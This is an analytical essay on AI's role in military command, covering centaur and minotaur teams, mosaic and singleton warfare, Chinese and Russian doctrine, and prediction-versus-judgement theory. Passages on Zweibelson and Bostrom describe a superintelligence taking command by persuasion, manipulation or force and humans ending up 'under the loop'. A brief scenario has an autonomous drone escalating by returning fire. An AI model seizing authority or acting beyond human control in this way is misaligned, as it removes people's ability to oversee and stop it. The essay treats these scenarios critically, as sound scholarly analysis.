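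Sparrow and Henschke add that machines already direct people in some civilian workplaces. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides what to ship and sends instructions to workers' handheld devices on what to collect and where. It also assigns goods to whatever location will save time, rather than to fixed places, so workers couldn't find them without it. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes that an algorithm assigns, while sensors report their speed and driving, and some systems penalise them automatically. They say that such teams spread mainly because they were easier to build than alternatives such as self-driving trucks.

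The same arrangement could appear in an artillery battery, where people would tow, position and load the guns while software chose the targets and perhaps aimed and fired. It could also appear in an infantry squad. The US Army was developing a mixed-reality headset for soldiers and had asked industry about software that would detect targets, predict enemy tactics and serve as a "digital battlefield assistant".

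Sparrow and Henschke doubt that such software would remain an assistant. Automation bias would tend to make soldiers defer to it once it had proved reliable. It would also use sensor data that the soldiers couldn't see, so overriding it would often be a mistake that endangered the squad. Its advice would at first carry psychological weight and eventually have the force of an order. This is the most original part of their argument, because it explains how an army could buy software for centaurs and end up with minotaurs without anyone deciding to put a machine in command.

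They suspect that this has already happened with the C-RAM. They write that if the operator is unlikely to contradict the system, the team is a minotaur, whatever its designers intended. A high approval rate alone wouldn't prove that the team is a minotaur, though, because the test is how often the operator refuses when a friendly helicopter is there.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that faster combat leaves less time for human decisions, so armies that let machines make more decisions will tend to beat armies that don't.

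The warehouse comparison is the weakest step in the argument. Amazon owns the building, numbers the shelves and tracks every parcel, and no enemy is moving the parcels or sending false readings. This order helps software give good instructions, but it also helps robots move about, and Amazon's warehouses already use many robots. A battlefield too disorderly for robots to cross may also be too disorderly for software to direct people across. If a program orders a platoon over a field that turned to swamp overnight, the soldiers will discover the error at once, but the program may have no record of it unless they report back. Sparrow and Henschke recognise part of this problem when they say that machines can't yet direct whole operations well because simulations don't represent terrain, weapons and people accurately enough. But the same difficulty could affect a program in charge of one platoon.

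### Robot bodies in 2026

The premise that robots' physical abilities lag behind AI's mental abilities now only partly holds. In the 2023 exchange, Sparrow said that a chatbot could write passable orders for deploying troops, but no robot could go over and empty a wastepaper basket. By July 2026, a Google model could walk a humanoid robot across a room and tidy up, The Next Web reported in *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The robot was still far from doing the chore as easily as a person would, according to the article.

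Google DeepMind released a successor in November, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents as more dexterous and reliable. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports that in laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids, the success rate was 30 to 100 per cent higher than before, depending on the task. It also reports a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, in which a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time, though Google did not disclose how many attempts it made or how long they took.

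That is impressive for a factory but less reassuring for a gun crew, whose work consists of many steps in a row. If a robot performed each of twenty steps with 96 per cent reliability, and the failures were independent, it would complete the sequence without a mistake only about 44 per cent of the time. A factory can stop to pick up a dropped bracket, but a crew under fire has less room for error and works in rain and darkness on uneven ground.

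Progress has nevertheless surprised specialists. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult household tasks admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but robots could learn such tasks from video of people steering them through the motions hundreds of times.

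General-purpose language models can now also control robots, within limits. Researchers at Anthropic found that these models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller trained for movement. Newer models are substantially better, though they still can't control a humanoid without such a controller. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on an MIT website, also notes long delays between commands, because the models run slowly and depend on internet connections.

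The lag is therefore smaller than in 2023 but still large enough to matter for infantry. In the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, Barry and Wilcox quote the land-warfare analyst Jack Watling, who thinks autonomous systems are unlikely to match the movements of an infantry section in the foreseeable future. Ground robots carry supplies and evacuate the wounded in the war in Ukraine, but mostly with a person steering them from a distance. Sparrow and Henschke make little allowance for this combination. It is the most literal form of the centaur, because a human directs the robot's body and the robot doesn't have to interpret the terrain itself. However, remote control needs a working link and usually an operator for each machine.

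Better robots would weaken the minotaur prediction without necessarily making centaurs more likely. If a robot could load a howitzer by itself, the team would no longer need a person for the physical work, but software could still choose the targets, leaving no person in either role. Sparrow and Henschke suggest investing in robots to avoid minotaurs, but warn that software able to handle the physical world might also be better at command. Sparrow expects robots to take over war in space and much of it under the sea, while people continue to fight as infantry. On that view, the minotaur forecast applies mainly to land forces and to the crews who maintain ships and weapons.

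### Whether soldiers should take orders from machines

Sparrow and Henschke argue that armies may have a duty to let machines direct soldiers, though both writers find the prospect disturbing. It could prevent soldiers from firing on their own side. Commanders also owe their troops protection from unnecessary risk, and software that finds and ranks threats faster would give the enemy fewer chances to shoot. And a country fighting for a just cause has a moral reason to field the strongest force it can.

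The argument from friendly fire doesn't show that machines need authority over soldiers, because software can help prevent friendly fire without it. The C-RAM's software already marks off a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft without commanding any soldier. A system that blocked rifle fire towards friendly positions would restrict soldiers, but it wouldn't command them either. The argument from survival is stronger, but it depends on good evidence that the machine's orders save lives. In the exchange with Scharre, Sparrow said he worried about how anyone would know the systems were reliable enough.

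One ethical objection is that a machine would use soldiers as cannon fodder, for instance to clear the way for a more powerful unmanned system. Sparrow and Henschke split this into two complaints. The first is that the machine would waste lives, which is really a doubt about its performance that lower casualties would answer. The second is that human lives should never depend on a machine's decision, an objection that would remain even if casualties fell.

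In a hypothetical battalion, a human commander's plan would probably lead to thirty deaths, spread across the battalion, while a machine's plan would probably lead to twenty, all in one platoon sent forward as a decoy. Even though fewer soldiers would die overall, the members of that platoon might still object to being chosen by a machine.

Sparrow and Henschke consider two philosophical versions of the second complaint. The first draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat one another merely as tools. It is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier the respect this requires. The second draws on republican political theory, which defines freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power. A machine can't take part in the exchange of reasons that makes power legitimate, so its power over soldiers may always be arbitrary. Sparrow and Henschke see merit in both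 objections but admit that they also apply to human commanders. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and military necessity sometimes leads officers to treat soldiers in ways they could not justify to them. Sparrow and Henschke are left with an intuition that human beings are valuable in a way machines are not, and that putting machines in charge reverses this.

In an interview about the article, Sparrow offered what may be a better reason. He said a machine can generate an explanation for an order, but it has no "skin in the game" and doesn't stand behind what it says. In a later conversation with Lushenko and colleagues, he added that computers will not feel regret, stand trial for war crimes or explain a death to a grieving relative. A human officer who sacrifices a platoon can face a court and the families. This objection doesn't rule out every machine-made plan,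 because an officer with time to understand the decoy plan could adopt it and answer for it. Without that time, the officer would be blamed for what was really the machine's decision. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the law will do roughly this, by holding someone further up the chain of command responsible.

They also point to a problem for supporters of autonomous weapons, who would find it difficult to explain why a machine may choose which people to kill if it may not order a soldier into danger. An army that banned machine commanders but bought autonomous weapons would reserve human judgement for decisions about its own troops' lives.

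Machine direction would also have practical drawbacks. Sparrow imagines a soldier at a checkpoint in an occupied town who, when asked why they are there, answers, "A computer told me to be here." He thinks that would be disastrous for winning over the population. He also wonders why anyone would volunteer to grease a submarine's engines and reload its torpedoes while the onboard computer decides what to attack. If recruitment fell as a result, machine direction would be less effective than it appeared from its record in battle.

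### Scharre's reply

In the exchange, Scharre called the article compelling, agreed that AI had advanced faster at office work than at physical labour, and gave up the claim that human-machine teams play the best chess. He asked whether Sparrow and Henschke were recommending minotaurs or warning against them, and argued that armies have a choice. He offered no new argument that centaurs would outperform minotaurs.

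Scharre said that some tasks should go to whoever or whatever does them better. If a machine drives more safely than a person, letting it drive will save lives. But people may need to keep other tasks even where a machine could do them, and he described decisions about the use of force as the essence of the military profession. He also gave reasons to doubt that armies would adopt whatever performs best. China and the United States use facial recognition very differently, which shows that societies can choose how to use a technology. AI accounted for about one per cent of the US defence budget at the time, although a former defence secretary had said it was his top priority. Armed forces also protect their identities, as sailors did when they resisted the move from sail to steam.

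Game-playing programs sometimes make moves whose value people understand only much later. Scharre expected armed forces to welcome speed and precision from AI but to be very hesitant about a move that looks strange and comes without an explanation. If he is right, software may gain control fastest in narrow, quick tasks such as ranking air threats, where its choices look familiar, and more slowly in tasks where its advantage is making choices no officer would have thought of.

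Sparrow replied that formal choices may matter less than habits. He suspected that officers were already using chatbots for routine correspondence, some of it important, and thought a formal ban would not stop the practice from spreading. He also regarded the centaur as partly a sales pitch. Vendors tell professionals that the machine will do the dull work and leave them the parts they love, because few people would buy a machine marketed as their replacement. A country whose enemy had gained an advantage from AI command would struggle to reject using it on moral grounds.

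By the end, Sparrow and Scharre disagreed less than their metaphors suggest. Sparrow expected a mixture of centaurs and minotaurs, and said that the label depends on the size of the unit considered. A squad that takes orders from software is a minotaur, but if a human officer commands the software, the larger unit may look like a centaur. Scharre has since moved towards the minotaur forecast in one respect. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said he expected AI to take on more of the cognitive side of war and thought that the pace of war might exceed human abilities, perhaps after several decades. His case for human control now depends less on people being better at the work and more on armies deciding that people should do it.

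### Machine direction in tactics only

In *Strategic Centaurs*, written for the Modern War Institute, William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College accept much of the minotaur forecast. They expect fast combat, where human involvement will look like a delay, to evolve naturally towards machine direction. They say this may be appropriate at the tactical and operational levels, but they want commanders to resist it at the strategic level, because decisions about starting and ending wars raise moral questions that data can't fully measure.

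*Neocentaur*, by Barry and Wilcox, adds that below the strategic level an army should allow machine direction only "by deliberate fiat", meaning that a commander has to authorise it knowingly. This condition is a sensible answer to Sparrow and Henschke's account of advice that slowly turns into orders, but it works only if somebody notices the change. A commander who has authorised a targeting program may not realise that the staff have stopped questioning it.

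Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox also cite the finding that a human adds nothing in chess when a move has to be made within a minute, as a sign that centaurs (human-machine teams) break down under time pressure. This would fit their division of labour, since strategists usually have longer than a minute. But Scharre had already conceded that in chess the human no longer helps at any speed. Having more time is therefore a poor reason by itself to expect people to outperform machines at strategy, and the argument for keeping people in that role has to rest on the moral and political content of the decisions.

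A more basic difficulty is that decisions at one level can affect the others. The same writers say that rapid, AI-assisted operations can give the physical actions of a squad or a brigade strategic effects, and *Neocentaur* describes small-unit leaders becoming strategic leaders. If a squad's decision to fire across a border can widen a war, then software that directs the squad has some influence over strategy, even if no general uses it for planning. Restricting machines to directing tactics would then require limiting which tactical decisions they direct, such as by excluding any attack near a border or on a nuclear-armed enemy's forces.

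Although Sparrow has doubts about human command in battle, he sets nearly the same limit as the Army writers. He told Lushenko and Henschke that an order such as "Win this war" is at the wrong level to give to an AI, and he told Scharre that no state should start a war because a machine chose the moment. He also warned that the reasons leading armies towards machine command in battle apply just as strongly to letting machines decide on a first strike.

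## Machines in the high command: mosaic and singleton warfare

In Lushenko's two strategic outcomes, leaders make the final decision in mosaic warfare and the AI makes it in singleton warfare. Both names had other meanings before Lushenko adopted them, and some of the assumptions behind those meanings don't suit decisions made by a government.

### Mosaic warfare as a way to build a force

Mosaic warfare began as an idea about what armed forces should buy. In *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017), officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worried that stealth aircraft, precision munitions and advanced satellites no longer gave the United States much advantage because other countries could get comparable technology. New weapons also took so long to develop, sometimes decades, that their electronics could be obsolete on delivery.

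DARPA wanted to rely less on a few expensive machines that each do everything. A fighter aircraft carries its own sensors, weapons and pilot, so an enemy who shoots it down removes all three. DARPA's idea was to divide these functions among many cheaper systems, like the tiles of a mosaic, and combine them as the battle required, so that losing a few would not disable the whole force. Magnuson (2018), in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, described commanders picking crewed and uncrewed weapons from a list and fitting them together into a battle plan. Breaking Defense reported a similar account from Timothy Grayson, who directed the DARPA office behind the idea. He said the plan would not exist until a field commander built it from whatever was available at the time.

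Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) turned the metaphor into a detailed proposal in *Mosaic Warfare*. DARPA paid for their study, and Patt had been deputy director of the same office, so they were hardly neutral judges, though they admit that the benefits are still largely theoretical. They would keep most existing ships and aircraft but suggest, for example, replacing a group of three destroyers with one frigate and several uncrewed vessels. They estimate that their model force would cost roughly $100 billion, or about 5% of planned US procurement up to 2035.

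Mosaic warfare aims to confuse an enemy more than to wear it down. Clark and colleagues think sensors have become so common that hiding is nearly impossible. They would let the enemy see the parts of the force but leave it unsure what each part is for, since the same drone might be a scout, a decoy or a radio relay. A 2021 symposium paper published by NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, calls the benefit of having more possible plans than the opponent an "optionality advantage".

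A force with so many parts would overwhelm a human staff, so Clark and colleagues give much of the management to software, an arrangement they call "human command and machine control". On the coast of the island state imagined earlier, a major might use it as follows:

1. The major decides on an approach and enters a task, such as stopping the transports bound for one beach, with an estimate of the enemy's strength.
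2. The software lists the units it can still reach, and the major chooses which of them to make available.
3. Each of these units sends a bid containing its position, condition and capabilities. A fully fuelled sea drone nearby would make a better bid than a damaged one ten miles off.
4. The software simulates combinations of the bidders and proposes one or more plans.
5. The major accepts a plan, or changes the task and runs the program again.
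6. Staff officers send out the orders, although the software might later do this itself.

Clark and colleagues compare the process to a ride-hailing app. They expect the process to produce some plans that no human staff would think of. Such a plan might look less likely to succeed than a textbook plan but work better in practice, because the enemy would not expect it either.

Listing only the units within reach deliberately departs from network-centric warfare, an American concept from the 1990s that depended on a senior commander who could see and talk to everyone. Clark and colleagues expect jamming to make that impossible. They propose that the chain of command follow whatever radio links survive, so that a junior officer cut off from headquarters could still run a small force, using software instead of a planning staff.

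In this scheme, human command reduces the speed gained from the software whenever the major sends a plan back. Clark and colleagues also expect commanders to accept recommendations more readily as the software builds up a good record. Players in their war games tended to accept the software's plans without much question, but Clark and colleagues attribute this to the games, in which the software did no real modelling and the units were extremely simplified.

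They do, however, distinguish their concept, which needs only narrow AI, from a system that would choose the tasks, write its own orders and approve its own plan, which they call general AI. That label is odd, since a careless government could give the same authority to a fairly simple program. But the distinction is sensible, because it depends on what people allow the software to decide rather than on how capable it is.

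Procurement is a more ordinary obstacle. *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*, from the US think tank RAND, concludes that the Pentagon probably can't buy and approve new tiles fast enough to keep up with operations, even if the cost were reasonable.

### Moving the term up to strategy

DARPA described its combinations of systems as useful at "the tactical, operational, and campaign levels". Lushenko's grid puts mosaic warfare one level higher, with decisions about the aims and direction of a war. This version keeps some of DARPA's concept, including human supervision and software that searches for ways to confront an enemy with several problems at once. Lushenko equates it with "hyperwar", a term used by the retired US Marine general John Allen, and gives examples of work on its components, such as a Pentagon program for forecasting threats in real time.

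The bidding process does not work for strategic decisions. It depends on the major having already set the task, much as a ride-hailing app can find the nearest car because the passenger has already chosen a destination. Strategy consists largely of deciding what the task should be. A cabinet deciding whether to defend an outlying island or trade it for a ceasefire has no list of units that could bid for the job, and its members may not agree on what would count as a good result. Software could still help by forecasting the enemy's reaction to each choice, but that is a different and harder problem than matching drones to ships.

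Lushenko's version also puts the software beside the leaders at the top, whereas Clark and colleagues want to spread command down to officers who have lost contact with their superiors. By Lushenko's definitions, the major on the coast is practising centaur warfare, which would start to become minotaur warfare if the software began sending crews orders that nobody had reviewed. Evidence about the original concept therefore applies mostly to the tactical half of the grid. A war game in which a force of many small units beats a traditional one provides little evidence about whether a president with an AI adviser would choose better war aims.

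### Three meanings of "singleton"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed "singleton", the mathematical term for a set with only one member, to describe a world with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. Its defining feature, in a passage quoted in *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), is "some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems". This agency could be an AI or a sufficiently effective world government run entirely by people, although no empire or ideology has come close to forming one.

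Zweibelson focuses mainly on an AI singleton, a machine far more intelligent than any human that controls a whole civilisation, including its armed forces and nuclear weapons. The paradox in the title is that such a machine might end war for everyone or cause a catastrophic war between those who have it and those still trying to build their own. Zweibelson adds that humans have devised every theory of war so far. A superintelligent machine might have a different idea of what war is, and people might be unable to understand it.

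Lushenko's "AI general" has a much narrower scope than Bostrom's singleton. It directs the war of one state, whose enemies may have AI generals too. Two such states could fight each other for years, whereas Bostrom's definition allows only one singleton in the world. Zweibelson had already used "singleton" more loosely, applying it also to an AI that runs defence for a single nation or group.

The meanings also differ in how capable the machine must be. Zweibelson's singleton must be superintelligent, while Lushenko's AI general needs only a government willing to obey it. A sufficiently reckless government could appoint an existing language model today, so doubts about whether superintelligence will ever arrive are no reason to dismiss singleton warfare in Lushenko's sense.

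### Zweibelson's path out of the loop

Zweibelson's *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* describes how people might lose control of war in stages. The title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to advanced computers like slow whale songs. The argument has six steps, some better supported than others.

| Step | Support that Zweibelson offers |
|---|---|
| People start in the loop, because weapons have always been tools that people direct | A sketch of more than 40 centuries of warfare |
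| People move on to the loop as weapons outpace human reactions | Existing missile defences; the speed of hypersonic weapons and drone swarms |
| People fall off the loop when there is too much for anyone to watch | A comparison with Twitter, where software filters some 500 million posts a day |
| Rivalry keeps states from holding back | An assertion that competitors will build whatever one's own side does not |
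| AI becomes general, then superintelligent | An assumption; Zweibelson calls general AI "decades away, if ever possible" |
| People end up "under the loop", with a machine deciding everything that matters | The view of some AI theorists that nobody could control a superintelligence |

The early steps of the argument have some observable support. Defences against rockets work faster than their operators, and more fast weapons would presumably lead to more such defences. The comparison with Twitter is weaker. Zweibelson partly concedes this by noting that removing spam isn't the same as choosing whom to kill. A platform can also restore a post that its software deleted by mistake, whereas a mistaken killing can't be reversed.

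However, the need for speed does not explain why AI would take over the high command. A government choosing its war aims usually has days or weeks, where a missile crew may have seconds, and most of that time goes on disagreements between people that a faster computer would not settle. Zweibelson therefore also has to claim that AI will judge strategy better than people do and that leaders will then give up their authority to it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since presidents keep their authority even though they already have advisers who know far more than they do about almost everything.

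Zweibelson describes another route to the same end, in which a superintelligence takes authority by persuasion, manipulation or force. This leaves no need to explain why leaders would volunteer to hand over command, but it depends entirely on the assumption that nobody could contain such a machine. In an alternative version, humans with genetic or electronic enhancements, rather than an AI, become so capable that they take over the loop, and ordinary people still end up under it.

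The assumption about general AI looks more plausible than it did in 2023. Zweibelson illustrated the narrowness of AI with IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but would have failed if the producers had changed a single rule. The language models that now write orders and steer robots are not tied to one task, and the estimate that people would dominate battlefield decisions for another "decade or two" may prove too long.

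Zweibelson answers sceptics by recalling that in 1903, weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* said the aeroplane might be as much as ten million years away. The story is a fair warning against dismissing forecasts confidently, but it would support any forecast equally well. Zweibelson calls *Whale Songs* a thought piece, and it is most useful read that way, even though much of it is written in the future tense.

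### Whether AI could give one state decisive superiority

A singleton in Bostrom's sense could also arise through conquest or coercion, if AI made one state so strong that no other could resist it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this is plausible. In passages collected in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that once AI rapidly improves itself, a state with a lead of a few months could have vastly superhuman systems while its rivals had only roughly human-level ones. The leader could then invent weapons that its rivals could not match, and its advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

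In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise that retaliation too, and other states would survive at its discretion. Only a strategic monopoly would produce anything like Bostrom's singleton, because a state with subnuclear dominance could bully a nuclear power but would still have to fear provoking a nuclear attack.

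*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage requires undermining a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. That standard is hard to meet. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives, and one might be enough to destroy several cities. Those who believe decisive superiority is possible would reply that the attempts need not be independent. A new kind of sensor might reveal all ten submarines, or a cyberattack might stop the launch order from reaching any of them.

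Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, think AI is unlikely to make nuclear forces vulnerable on that scale in the foreseeable future. They worry more about smaller changes, such as better tracking of mobile launchers or detection of submarines, because leaders who doubt their weapons would survive have a reason to use them early in a crisis. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone a winning advantage.

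Rivals can also develop countermeasures. Clark and colleagues describe how British and German engineers in the Second World War repeatedly jammed, deceived or evaded each other's bomber-navigation and submarine-detection equipment. Each innovation stayed useful for a shorter time than the one before. But the Allies won these contests by spreading new equipment through their forces faster than Germany did. If AI mainly speeds up adaptation, the leading state might introduce a new weapon each time its rivals caught up with the last.

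A further objection is that AI may spread to other states. *The Manhattan Trap* compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and argues that if AI spreads gradually through many economies, other states can keep rough military parity. DARPA's reason for inventing mosaic warfare supports this objection. Stealth and precision weapons had once looked like a lasting American advantage, but that advantage did not last.

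The dispute depends on whether the leader would pull ahead faster than others could copy or counter its work. Aschenbrenner's few months seem a short time to turn superhuman research into superhuman armed forces, because somebody still has to test the new weapons and mass-produce them. Cyberweapons are the exception, as they need no factories. A strategic monopoly also wouldn't necessarily put an AI in command. A human government could hold the monopoly, with AI doing the research and human generals giving the orders.

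### Chinese and Russian ideas about AI command

American writers introduced the terms "mosaic" and "singleton", but other armed forces have their own ways of thinking about AI command. For *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) read Chinese and Russian military journals, books and official documents from 2014 to October 2024 to identify the assumptions that writers in each country share.

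Chinese theory divides the history of war into forms, each arising from the technology of its time: cold weapons, firearms, mechanised war and today's "informatised" war, which is based on sensors, networks and guided munitions. The next form is "intelligentised" war, in which AI has a central role. The Communist Party and the armed forces decide which form officially prevails and are meant to base their strategy on it, so these categories matter more than a Western theorist's would. Official sources describe warfare in general as only in the earliest stage of intelligentisation and give no date for its full arrival.

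Many Chinese authors expect people and AI to share the work of command as a "hybrid intelligence". A commander would state broad objectives, and the system would return several plans for the commander to choose from and develop. This closely resembles what Clark and colleagues propose. Chinese writers also expect changing combinations of people and small uncrewed systems to replace fighters and destroyers. Puranen and Kukkola liken this to the American concept of mosaic warfare.

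Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng look much further ahead in a 2021 book, which divides the change into three phases. Until about 2030, AI does routine work such as analysing intelligence. Around the 2050s, autonomous drones and small swarms increasingly fight without their human commanders in the loop. In a final phase, which Hu and Sun do not date, general AI takes charge of whole formations and decides by itself how to design and conduct operations. Even then, it has less authority than Lushenko's AI general, which also decides what the war is for.

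A few Chinese scholars draw hopeful conclusions. Pang Hongliang, of China's National Defence University, foresees great powers fighting limited wars mainly with robots, at sea or in deserts, where few people would die. Pang also expects cheaper wars to be more frequent. The prediction of limited war assumes that a state whose robots have lost would accept defeat rather than turn to other weapons, which seems optimistic when the stakes are high.

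Russian writers are more cautious. They start from the Soviet tradition of automated command systems, which follow fixed rules and don't learn, and mostly see AI as a better tool for the same purpose. Some claim it can make decisions on incomplete information in fast-changing conditions, and some would use it at the strategic level to forecast threats and plan weapons purchases. But on the whole they give it a supporting role in command and show little interest in merging human and machine judgement. They dwell instead on the danger that AI might help an enemy destroy Russia's leadership or nuclear forces in a surprise attack. Chinese authors more often see a chance to "leap" past the United States.

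Published work by professors and officers is an imperfect guide to what armies will do. Puranen and Kukkola acknowledge that Russian theoretical debates don't entirely match how the armed forces prepare, and that the war in Ukraine has turned attention back to large conventional battles. Both countries also compare themselves with American projects, so some of their forecasts may reflect what they believe the United States is building.

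### Two routes into the decision to go to war

Most discussion of military AI is about how states fight, but AI could also influence whether they fight. Erskine and Miller describe two ways this could happen with existing technology.

Automated self-defence could start a war if a government lets a machine respond to certain threats without waiting for approval. The machine might be software that retaliates against a cyberattack, or an underwater drone that meets another country's drone. In a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, which Erskine and Miller summarise, an underwater vehicle classifies a warning shot as an attack and returns fire. A human captain would recognise the shot as a signal to back off.

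This is the extreme case of a tactical decision with strategic effects, and it does not fit neatly into Lushenko's grid. A state could lose control over the start of a war even with every general and minister still in place, and a rule against AI generals would not prevent this.

The other route is advice, which AI already provides indirectly through the intelligence reports that leaders read. More direct uses are in development. Contractors working with US special forces, for example, have tested software for predicting Taliban attacks. Erskine and Miller consider wider use in decisions for war "imminent and inevitable", because people in so many other fields use AI for advice and no state wants to fall behind. They also admit that the prospect remains speculative, and their evidence does not show that it is inevitable. Any one state's decisions to go to war are few and seldom alike, so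 they give software less to learn from than the many past raids used to predict new ones.

Erskine and Miller mainly fear that leaders will mistake fluent text for considered judgement and defer to it. They hold that language models only imitate reasoning. Others would dispute this, but the concern applies even if the models can reason, because leaders can also rely too heavily on an adviser who reasons well, particularly when they cannot check how it reached its conclusion. A government has to justify a war to its citizens and to other states, and "the system assessed an attack as likely" is a weak justification if nobody can explain the assessment.

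The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work appears in Erskine and Miller's collection, suggests that AI could also help tired and frightened people picture a situation clearly and concentrate on the few options worth discussing. This is the best case for mosaic warfare in Lushenko's sense, and it depends on the software improving leaders' thinking rather than replacing it.

Leaders also might not get one clear recommendation. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them jealous of one another, and Erskine and Miller expect them to build separate AI systems. A president might hear from one system that an enemy is preparing to strike and from another that it is only holding an exercise. That disagreement might at least force a human to decide. But if officials combined the two answers first, the president would see a single confident assessment and never learn that the systems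 had disagreed.

Nuclear weapons raise the stakes of both routes. Several nuclear powers have said that people will keep the decision to use them, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether all would keep that commitment. Faster military AI would leave less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker state losing ground might want a machine that could retaliate even after an attack had killed its leaders. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. The same work acknowledges that delegation could make decisions more rational, but warns that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had compromised its computers.

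Leaders who installed such a machine would have set the conditions under which it fires, so they would still be in control if control in advance is enough. Nathan Wood defends that view for weapons with narrow limits on area and time, but a retaliation system has neither limit. It might wait for decades, and its designers could never test it against a real nuclear attack.

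## Theories of what keeps humans in or pushes them out

The best-developed case for expecting people to keep a large role in war comes from economics. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that AI makes people more important because it does only one part of decision-making.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

On this account, a decision has four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of a blurred shape in a satellite picture. Judgement means deciding how much each possible result is worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay's example, in The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, is that a program can forecast rain, but a person must decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella.

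Machine learning has made prediction easier, which increases demand for the data and judgement used with it, just as a fall in the price of bread increases demand for butter. An intelligence section that once assessed 20 sightings a day and now receives 2,000 has a hundred times as many occasions to judge whether a sighting matters.

So how much a machine can take over depends on whether there is plenty of good data and whether people can say clearly in advance what they want. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an earlier version of the argument, combines the two conditions in a grid.

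| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgement** | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

Software can order spare parts for a supply depot because the depot has years of records and everyone agrees that the trucks should run. A weapon set to destroy enemy tanks also has a clear goal, but it will act on bad information if its makers had few pictures of the enemy's newest tanks or of the local tractors. A planning staff has plenty of reports, but its mission keeps changing, and data collected for last week's aim may be useless for this week's. Strategy lacks both relevant data and clear goals, because few past wars resemble the present one and leaders disagree about what they want from it.

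Of Lushenko's outcomes, the theory favours people working with AI in planning and counts heavily against an AI general. Under the theory, who decides within an army also depends on whether a commander can specify a judgement beforehand. If so, one decision can govern thousands of machine actions, and authority is concentrated at the top. If not, people at every level have to interpret each prediction as it arrives. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the second situation to be more common in combat, which would give junior personnel more to decide.

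They also expect that if an army's strength depends on good data and clear judgement, its enemies will adapt by corrupting the data and trying to divide its leaders, making wars longer and less decisive. NDU Press (2026), the US National Defense University's publisher, describes an accelerating contest to degrade adversaries' analytics, which fits the prediction about corrupted data.

The grid's main limitation is that it shows where automation should work well, which may differ from where armies automate. An army can buy a bad system and keep it for years. Armies can also change the conditions that determine how well automation works. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, expects armies that adopt AI to develop more formal procedures, because AI performs best in orderly institutions. A headquarters that standardises its reports and writes more detailed rules of engagement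 makes its work easier to automate, whether or not its decisions improve.

The theory would be hard to defend if armies that relied heavily on AI cut their planning staffs, gave junior officers fewer decisions to make, and fought better as a result.

### Whether machines still lack judgement

The premise that only humans can provide judgement no longer holds as a claim about what machines can produce. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that machines do not understand why their predictions matter. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had gone further in *Prediction Machines* (2018), writing that only humans provide judgement because only they can express the relative rewards of different actions. That was a fair description of an image classifier, but a language model in 2026 can rank a list of war aims, weigh a bridge's military value against the needs of the town that uses it, and revise its answer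 when told that the government cares more about the town. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports sophisticated reasoning by leading models in simulated nuclear crises.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Ministers choose how much territory to give up for peace, so a better model couldn't discover the answer in the data. It might predict their choice, and would probably do so well where many past decisions exist. If a military lawyer has ruled on 5,000 proposed strikes, for example, a model trained on those rulings could anticipate the next one. That would turn a judgement into a prediction and make the task easier to automate. A government facing its first invasion in seventy years has no comparable record on which to train a model.

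Better models therefore reduce the need for human judgement in repetitive work first. Humans still decide strategy, mainly because the data are sparse and the choice belongs to the government. But a government can give that authority away, so the theory in this form is a weaker forecast than Goldfarb and Lindsay intended.

A greater need for human judgement also doesn't guarantee that officers will judge well. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) warns that tools based on language models can undermine human thought and communication. If so, officers could become worse at judging as their judgement becomes more valuable.

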